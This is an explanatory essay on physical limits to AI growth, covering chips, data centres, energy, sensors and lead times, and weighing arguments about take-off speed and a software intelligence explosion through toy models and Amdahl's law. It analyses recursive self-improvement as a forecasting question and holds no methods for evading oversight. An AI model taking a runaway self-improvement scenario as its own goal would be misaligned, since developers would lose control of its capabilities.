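# Physical limits on the growth of AI capability: sensors, real-world data, data centres and energy

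## What AI growth needs from the physical world, and what take-off speed means

Physical limits on the growth of AI capability arise because developers need chips, buildings, electricity, instruments and measured data before their systems can improve or observe more of the world. Developers can copy better AI software onto all their machines within hours, but the machines take months or years to make, house and connect to power. Some forecasters expect this delay to stretch the transition from human-level AI to far more capable AI over many years. Others think that better software, or robots that build factories, could shorten the transition to months.

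### Chips, buildings and electricity

AI models run on specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. This work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a model means adjusting it until it captures the patterns in its data. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026), puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one of these calculations every second, they would need about 400 million years. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

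AI companies use many times as much compute (computing power) on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models as on the final training run, Ostrovsky writes. They need additional compute for inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A shortage of chips therefore limits research as well as products.

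Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. The unit is based on specifications rather than measured performance, and it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can make a large difference. In a November 2026 finding listed under Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Jason Li estimated that capacity for running AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year,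 while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

Making an AI chip involves several firms. A company such as Nvidia or Google designs it, and TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies supply most of the fast memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most complex machines used in the factories. Output grows only as fast as the slowest part of this supply chain, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out, and in late 2025 that part was probably memory.

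The chips then need a data centre. The largest that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 was New Carlisle, an Amazon and Anthropic site with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). The city of San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs $32 billion and a plot larger than 450 soccer fields. Less than half of the electricity in such a data centre reaches the chips, and much of the rest is used to cool them.

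Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it draws over a period, measured in watt-hours. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At full capacity they would use about 263 TWh a year, but they do not always run at full capacity, so they use less. All data centres, including those not used for AI, used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. That is an average draw of 47 GW.

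Power usually limits the pace of AI growth more tightly than energy does. A grid may have plenty of fuel for the year but no spare capacity for a new data centre on the hottest afternoon in August. According to Ostrovsky, the US grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25 per cent, all of it at peak times. Operators have yet to solve the technical problems of switching data centres off when asked.

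### Sensors, laboratories and perceptual reach

Data has to be collected before chips can process it. Sensors such as cameras, microphones, telescopes and gene sequencers record events. Other data has to come from laboratory experiments. To learn how a new chip material behaves, for example, a researcher has to make some and test it. Robots could do the manual work in such experiments and in construction, and they collect data on touch, force and failure as they work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI might speed up its own development, predicts that AI will automate chip research later than software research, partly because hardware experiments take place in the physical world, which makes it harder to check automatically whether the work was any good.

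Perceptual reach is what an AI system can measure in the world, how finely, and how often. Epoch AI's work on data centres, though people do most of it, shows how an observer can extend that reach and how long that takes.

Most operators do not publish how much power their sites use, so Epoch AI's staff often infer it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. This method extracts more information from existing data without new instruments, and an AI system that learned it could apply it to every site on Earth as fast as its chips allowed. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the images limit what analysis can reveal. According to Epoch AI, a cooling system's true capacity can be double or half the estimate depending on fan speed, which a still image does not show. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days,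 clouds permitting, and sharp ones only occasionally. If builders broke ground between two images, analysing them cannot recover the exact day.

The operator's electricity meter already records the answer. Connecting to existing sensors like this one would replace an estimate with a measurement, and the wait would depend more on contracts, permission and law than on manufacturing. The third route is to build new sensors. Photographing every site hourly at high resolution, for example, would require designing, making and launching more satellites. Because this route depends on manufacturing and launches, anyone who argues that sensing will hold AI back has to show that the first two routes run out early.

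### Take-off and its speed

Take-off is the passage from AI that roughly matches human researchers to AI far beyond them, and take-off speed is how long that passage lasts. The usual bands come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the policy institute RAND, summarises them as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). The bands are crude because they leave out weeks and because the moderate band treats two months and five years alike, although a government would have very different options in the two cases. Much of the current disagreement is over durations that the bands don't separate well, with some people expecting a rapid take-off of weeks or months and others a gradual one of years.

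Bostrom also offered a formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of one chapter of the book, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, and physical limits count towards recalcitrance. If each further gain requires a new factory, recalcitrance rises, and even an enormous increase in research effort adds little speed.

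In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined take-off speed by its effect on the economy. Under his definition, a take-off is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow take-off would therefore mean growth averaging about 19 per cent a year over those four years.

AI's capability and its effect on the world can grow at different rates. A laboratory could build a far better system and keep it in-house for a year. Sarma and colleagues recount that when American manufacturing electrified, productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. Physical limits affect both kinds of growth. The availability of chips for experiments affects how fast capability grows,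 while robots, permits and factory floors mostly affect what that capability then does to the economy. We can therefore infer little about the speed of progress inside a laboratory from evidence that hospitals will adopt AI slowly, unless the laboratory depends on the outside world for money or data.

### Lead time, serial time and the arithmetic of a bottleneck

Lead time is the wait between ordering or starting something and having it in working use. It grows with the size of the purchase. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a lead time of about zero for renting chips, half a year for buying tens of thousands of them, one to two years for building a data centre, and four or five years for a new leading-edge chip factory, or fab.

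Serial time is the part of the wait that more workers or machines cannot shorten, because each step depends on the one before. Builders cannot install racks of chips in a hall before it has a roof, and Epoch AI assumes by default that 150 days pass between finishing the roof and first operation. Queues, negotiation and financial caution account for much of an ordinary lead time. Elon Musk's xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects typically take one to two years. Typical lead times are therefore a poor guide to the serial minimum, which may be far shorter.

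What remains after every shortcut matters a great deal, and simple arithmetic shows why. Take a project that lasts 100 days. AI speeds up 90 days' worth of the work a hundredfold and does nothing for the other 10. The project now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, so the whole runs about 9 times faster, not 100. In general, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

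Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the example, even infinitely fast AI would raise the overall speed-up only to a factor of 10. Halving the slow 10 days instead would raise it to about 17. Once AI has accelerated the easy parts, nearly all further gain comes from shortening the slow part, so people who want faster progress will work on that. The formula assumes that the project still consists of the same tasks. If researchers can replace some slow tests with more thinking, the slow share shrinks.

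Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, not how fast a total grows, and a long lead time need not slow that growth. Suppose a data centre takes four years to build, and builders start one gigawatt of capacity in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, and keep doubling. Nothing opens for four years. Then one gigawatt opens, followed by two the next year and four the year after. The capacity opened each year doubles annually, just as the starts did, but four years later. When the first gigawatt opens, another 30 are under construction, and somebody has had to commit to them before the first earned any money.

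Something like this is happening already. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The capacity of the AI chips that reach the market each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. All three doubling times are shorter than the typical time to build a data centre, and fabs take even longer. Growth can be this fast because construction projects overlap. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted more than 23 GW of data-centre capacity under construction worldwide at one time.

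Delay limits growth when each round has to wait for the results of the last. Investors may insist on waiting. Epoch AI expects them to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next step, while each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. On that reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035 instead of around 2030. The reason for waiting can also be technical, as when AI needs a new generation of chips before it can design the next. Growth then depends on how long a round lasts and how much it multiplies output. Long rounds can still produce fast growth if each one multiplies output enough. For example, a two-year round that multiplies output tenfold doubles it, on average, about every seven months.

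### Three views of the physical limit

One view is that physical limits determine how fast AI improves. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from AI far beyond human ability, because returns to research diminish or because hardware, data and theory limit progress. A second view is that software can improve faster than hardware, because AI researchers would keep finding better algorithms for existing chips, with a wait of about three months to train each new model. A third view is that AI would speed up the physical work too, by designing better chips and directing robots that build factories. The second and third views are compatible, and Forethought expects the feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production to start in that order. The disagreement is partly about how much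 of today's lead time comes from steps that must happen one after another, and whether more thinking can substitute for scarce compute and missing measurements. It is also about how much more can be learned from existing data and sensors, and whether robots can take over construction early enough to affect the take-off rather than only what follows it.

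## The case that measurement, experiment and construction set the pace

People who expect physical limits to set the pace of AI start from the premise that some facts cannot be deduced from existing data. Somebody has to measure them, which takes equipment and time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of particle physics, where there are plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

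Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the point exact. For two rival theories A and B,

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true).

If both theories predict the existing data equally well, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. A better reasoner may notice that the theories disagree about some old measurement after all, and much of science consists of noticing such disagreements. But if the theories agree about every old measurement, only a new one can distinguish between them.

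Even a simple question can also take many measurements to settle. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, and an observer must estimate that rate by flipping it. After 200 flips the estimate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many flips. An observer who thinks a million times faster learns almost nothing extra from the same 200 flips. The only ways to save time are to flip faster or to have 200 people flip identical coins at once.

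*Limits to Learning*, an online essay, connects this to the way language models improve. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Enlarging the model without adding data brings smaller and smaller gains. The essay treats size as thinking and data as observing, and concludes that a lack of data limits any mind, whatever it runs on. AlphaGo Zero, an apparent counterexample, overtook centuries of human knowledge of the board game Go within days. It could do this because people invented the rules of Go, so the program could generate as many games as it needed by playing against itself. Nobody has a complete rulebook for a living cell or a chip factory. The scaling laws describe particular training methods, though, and a better method can get more out of the same data, so they don't establish the minimum amount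 of observation a task requires.

### Amodei's five limits

In his essay, Amodei imagines AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would limit it. Economists ask how much an air force gains from another pilot when it has run out of planes, and Amodei wants people to ask the same about adding more intelligence. He lists five things that could run short or get in the AI's way.

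The speed of the outside world is one limit on progress. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to make, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that small measurement errors multiply, and then even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. People impose limits too, through laws, clinical trials and their reluctance to change habits. Physical laws set others, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Amodei argues that the speed of the outside world also limits AI's own learning, because a system that learns by acting in the world has to wait for the world to respond.

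He still expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that biology produces roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a large supply of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but gene editing with it was delayed another 25 years because nobody had realised it could be used that way.

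Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent if each experiment has a fixed delay and researchers can run huge numbers of them side by side. A single year would then be too short for the necessary repetitions, while ten years would allow several rounds. He admits that the figures are guesses, and they depend on his belief that most of the big discoveries can be made in parallel.

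He also expects the limits to be heavy at first and to loosen gradually as intelligence makes it possible to work around them. Researchers might, for example, develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, or build instruments that supply missing data. In a footnote he says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what AI can do.

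### Know-how that nobody has recorded

Amodei mostly discusses what powerful AI would do for other sciences. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, applies the data argument to AI development itself. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) says that fully automating AI research could plausibly lead to rapid growth in capability, but that this alone would not lead to superintelligence across all domains.

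Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI research and development draws on many skills people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are worth trying, running giant computer clusters and producing the chips inside them. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that practitioners have never written it down, and some depends on studies that nobody has carried out. Better sample efficiency, or learning more from the same amount of data, would not help where the data does not exist.

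For example, Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, talking through the job while doing it, and answering the AI's questions when it gets stuck. He suspects that developers would need months of such recordings just to begin, that their first attempt at training would fail, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add up to several years. Nobody has tried the experiment, so these durations are also guesses. But money alone might not solve the problem quickly, because the recordings have to accumulate while people work at their normal speed.

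The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Transformer, similarly suspects that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field it is to master. A trajectory is a step-by-step record of someone doing a task. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI models, already finds experts scarce. To train models against one kind of attack, he needs "red teamers", specialists who break into systems to test them, and the supply of good ones is limited.

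Developers can avoid some of this with synthetic data, which computers generate. It works well in mathematics and programming, because a machine can check the answers and keep the correct ones. For messier work, sceptics argue that a model cannot generate realistic data about a factory, for example, until it understands factories, and that it needs such data to understand them. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to overcome this problem by finding a learning method about as efficient as a person's. If he is right, the recordings at TSMC could be far shorter than Reed supposes, but some would still be necessary.

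### Speed limits outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after a laboratory has a capable model. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades.

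One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool that the software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it had been using information that would come too late to be useful. They take this as a reason for slow, careful deployment. It is weaker evidence that only use in hospitals could have revealed the mistake, since a more careful analyst might have found it in the original records.

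Their argument about knowledge is closer to Reed's. Narayanan summarised it in slides hosted by the World Bank: "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." Organisations keep much of what they know unwritten, and privacy rules stop them from pooling the rest. An AI system may therefore have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each firm, through repeated use and correction, a process that took two decades for self-driving cars. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will refuse to let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly, and should refuse.

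The economist Tyler Cowen also expects human bottlenecks to delay AI's effects. In a keynote posted as *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he says he thinks these bottlenecks will keep AI from raising economic growth beyond about 2.5 per cent a year, from about 2 per cent. He expects running experiments and gathering data for AI to become two big new categories of work.

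Narayanan restated the thesis at a machine learning conference in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he accepts that companies can achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, with AI systems building their own successors. He denies that superintelligence follows automatically, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, developing a medical treatment often requires clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years.

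Amodei, by contrast, attributes much of the length of trials to drugs that barely work, since researchers need large studies to detect small benefits. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. If AI mostly produced drugs with large, obvious effects, a good part of Narayanan's 10 to 15 years would disappear. Treatments for ageing would still be slow to test, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients live longer.

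### Steady progress from growing effort

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, claims in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress has been linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. He dismisses patent counts as evidence against this because they measure how many people work in a field. He makes the same complaint about counts of published papers in an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He explains the linear progress by arguing that no system exists in isolation. He told the AI Podcast that self-improvement is real, but that when one part of a system speeds up, another part becomes the bottleneck.

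The historical pattern alone would not rule out a very fast take-off. Suppose a field makes one unit of progress every 20 years, and each unit requires doubling the total work ever done in the field. A workforce that doubles every 20 years then produces steady progress, as Chollet describes. Now suppose AI multiplies the workforce a thousandfold overnight and holds it there. The next five units, a century's worth at the old pace, take about 11 months. The five after that take about 29 years. Progress therefore surges and then slows as the work gets harder, provided that laboratories, instruments and materials also expand a thousandfold. Chollet's conclusion depends mainly on his belief that these inputs, or something else, would fail to keep up with the workforce.

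Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed that belief in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a passage-by-passage response to a later essay by Chollet. Chollet had written that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown exponentially, so every input the economy needs must have kept up, or the economy must have found a way to do without it. He broadly accepted that recent science has progressed at a steady rate, but blamed this on human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to find inside a single AI system.

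Yudkowsky also objected to inferring that a great deal of experience is necessary from the fact that some is. An AI system might need to practise before it could control an unfamiliar body, but perhaps for three days rather than three decades. In the coin example, a couple of hundred flips bring the observer close to the right answer, and that may be enough. This is a good objection to arguments that rest only on the need for some data. But it doesn't show how much data chip-making or medicine requires, and his favourite example, AlphaGo Zero, learned a game in which it could generate its own data by playing itself.

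Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could do no new physics or biology experiments, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. By Amdahl's law, a fiftyfold gain would mean that thinking takes up about 98 per cent of the time in AI research, unless faster researchers could rearrange the work so that it needed less waiting. He did expect them to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. The economic record supports his view that people get round bottlenecks, but it provides little evidence of how quickly they do so, because the economy has had centuries to adjust.

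### Delaying take-off, slowing it, or stopping it from accelerating

These arguments are about different effects that people often confuse. Suppose that without physical limits, AI capability would first double in 12 months, and each later doubling would take half as long as the one before. The whole explosion would happen within two years. A physical limit could delay its start by three years but leave the rest unchanged. It could make every doubling take three times as long, so that the explosion took six years. Or it could set a minimum time for each doubling. If that minimum were three months, because each new model needs that long for training and testing, the doublings would take 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months. The growth rate would stop rising, but capability would still increase sixteenfold every year.

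Patel argues mainly that progress will be delayed, because AI cannot match experts in a field until somebody has collected their demonstrations. Reed extends that claim to AI research and adds that the same shortages would lengthen the take-off. Both need to account for the progress AI had made in AI research by 2026. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code by May. He also cites a November report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, the year would have brought about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. METR said the estimate was substantially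 uncertain. Outsiders cannot check it properly, because Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence.

Even with a smaller effect, software research could speed up before anyone records TSMC's engineers on camera. Reed would have to concede that much of the data for this research already existed, or that developers could generate it. His argument is much stronger for chip-making, where a few firms hold the know-how and mistakes use up materials.

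Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly claim that physical and human limits slow things down, but they disagree about how much. Amodei expects a century of progress in biology in a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic change over several decades. METR's estimate, which concerns Amodei's own company, suggests that AI assistance was already accelerating AI research before the "country of geniuses" he describes existed. He would have to concede that the limits in his footnote had not yet stopped this feedback from growing, though he said only that they would eventually.

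Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in the laboratory without giving up their main thesis, because they wrote that it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. But we can then learn little from it about a take-off defined by capability. Narayanan's position has also shifted somewhat. O'Reilly quotes his earlier statement that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the slow spread of technology. In the 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. In a note that September, he still warned against treating automated tasks as faster progress. He wrote that many software teams had handed nearly all their coding to AI but were releasing software only moderately faster. METR's estimate does concern progress, but it is based on benchmark scores,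 which he and Kapoor regard as a poor guide to usefulness.

Chollet makes the boldest claim, that self-improvement will not accelerate for long. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) defends a quantitative version in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he calculates that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. If the feedback were five times too weak, for example, each improvement would lead to another one a fifth as large. The total gain would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25, so the feedback would add a quarter to the original improvement and then die away.

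Naam wrote in September 2026 that he saw no runaway acceleration, and METR published its estimate six weeks later. If that estimate is about right, Chollet would have to concede that progress in at least one important field has not been steady, and that AI assistance accounts for most of the change. Neither he nor Naam would have to concede an explosion, because a weak feedback loop could also double the pace once before levelling off. They would find it very hard to explain several more doublings in a row without a matching increase in chips and spending. Naam noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that he could be the next to do so.

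## The case that software can improve faster than hardware is built

In a software intelligence explosion, AI capability would double several times in a row on a roughly fixed stock of chips. AI systems would take over AI research and find algorithms that get more out of the chips their developer already has. They could then do more research on the same chips, which would lead to still better algorithms. Nobody would have to build a factory or a power station between rounds, so hardware lead times would not limit the pace of improvement.

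### How the feedback loop works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from an AI system that can do any research task a remote employee of an AI company could do. Training such a system takes far more compute than running one copy, so once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies, probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model in early 2025. Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies then work on improving algorithms. If they find a way to do the same thinking with half the compute, the chips can run twice as many copies.

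The first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If a copy has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But Forethought roughly estimates that AI software was already doubling in efficiency about every six months with people doing the research, and guesses that automated researchers could shorten this to a month or two.

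Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. One researcher needs two months to write them, after which the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

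Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, each three quarters as long as the one before. The infinite series adds up to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. In reality, physical limits would end the process earlier, though nobody knows how far above the efficiency of the first automated researchers those limits lie.

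Progress accelerates, then, if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much research as the last, because the number of researchers has doubled in the meantime. Forecasters express this with a number, r. Davidson defines it by asking how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. One doubling of software requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Twice as many researchers share the work, which gives

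time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Each doubling takes as long as the last if r is exactly 1, less time if r is greater than 1, and more time if r is less than 1. With r = 3 and a first doubling of 30 days, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With r = 0.7 and the same first doubling, they take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would still become about 30 times more efficient in 300 days, so a low r does not rule out a very fast first year. The value of r is disputed, partly because experiments need compute, an objection that Davidson discusses in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

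### Getting more from the same evidence

The toy model also assumes that researchers inside a data centre never run out of things to learn from. People were arguing about this well before language models existed. Around 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked on an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth (how much information can pass between parts of a system at once) and delays due to the speed of light.

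In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel replied to the whole list. On empirical information, they accepted that certain experiments can't be sped up by running shorter ones in parallel. But they thought an experiment's speed often depends on the experimenter's intelligence. A researcher studying chip fabrication might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a cleverer one might find a tiny experiment that gives the same information sooner.

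They also argued that more scientists would find faster ways to experiment. Companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, but not that natural processes are too slow. If a shortage of scientists limits research today, it would be an odd coincidence if experiments were already running at their maximum speed too.

This is a good reason to expect some slack, but the coincidence is less odd than Loosemore and Goertzel suppose. A laboratory with a fixed budget will hire scientists and buy instruments until an extra dollar spent on either brings roughly the same gain. Ordinary budgeting therefore makes both scarce at once, and adding many AI scientists would help only until instruments became the main shortage. Their conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because they would still count a century-long climb to a thousand times human intelligence as an explosion of sorts. If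 software proved too complex to improve, they expected AI to develop faster hardware instead.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' time is scarcer than their equipment. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their instruments, and doubling the speed of every astronomer's thought might only make them more frustrated about limited telescope time. If AI made thinking abundant, he expected investment to move into faster instruments. He conceded that building these takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm.

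Yudkowsky compared that delay to one in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, and without them the figure would have been below 1. Because its growth depended on these late neutrons, the reaction took two minutes to double. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own. New sensors might delay an intelligence explosion in the same way. Each improvement could lead on average to more than one further improvement, but only as fast as the new instruments became available.

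He still doubted that the total wait would seem long to outside observers, because he thought minds differ enormously in how much they can learn from the same evidence and that people are very bad at it. A fast AI might spend subjective centuries going over data that scientists already have. He pictured a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every possible inference from what reaches it and planning the quickest way to get better tools. He also pointed out that learners who choose their own questions can learn at fundamentally different rates from those who only see answers to questions others chose.

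*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, objects to stories in which superintelligences draw impossible inferences from almost no data. Bayes' rule supports the objection where rival theories fit all the evidence equally well. Yudkowsky's claim is about cases where the evidence is sufficient but people have missed what it implies. Nobody has measured how much of science such cases make up.

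His favourite example was predicting a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. If AI could do this by thought alone, he expected molecular machines to follow very soon. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins, but it had learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and molecular machines did not quickly follow. AlphaFold is a narrow program, so this is only a weak test of what a superintelligence could do, but it suggests that solving a problem on a computer can depend on a great deal of earlier measurement.

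### Davidson's answer to the data shortage

Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to modern AI in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as extra Wikipedia articles. A developer short of quality needs better examples of skills that its data already shows, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems. A developer short of coverage has no examples of a skill, perhaps because nobody has recorded how to operate a certain factory machine.

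A data shortage could occur while people are still building AI that matches human researchers, during the software intelligence explosion, or afterwards, when AI has to learn thousands of other jobs. Davidson accepts that a shortage might significantly delay the first phase. There is plenty of computer code to learn from, but little data that demonstrates research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, still seems to improve mainly the skills a model practises. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of AI research. Davidson's main argument is therefore about what happens once the explosion starts, and is little help in predicting when it will start.

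He doesn't expect quantity to matter much during the explosion. Better software means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel is less sure that software has been improving this way. He suspects that developers have mostly added more and better data and made little progress on sample efficiency in training. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calculates from published scaling laws that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same performance.

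Developers would therefore need a different kind of learning algorithm to match people, and Davidson expects automated researchers to look for one. But he concedes that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better data, and that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved. These uncertainties weaken any forecast that simply extends the past trend.

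Davidson defines the start of the explosion as the point when a company's AI systems would make roughly as much research progress without people as its people would without AI. Together they might supply ten times as much thinking as the people alone. If thinking accounts for half of research progress and compute for the other half, software progress would speed up about threefold, the square root of ten. He expects AI at this point to be fast, numerous and knowledgeable, but to need far more data than a person to learn something new.

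That weakness leads to what he calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer, the network design behind most language models, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. A few papers on the new technique would not be enough, so AI would have to generate many varied examples, and models often learn less well from such synthetic data than from human writing. This disadvantage disappears once AI can learn a new idea from as little material as a person needs.

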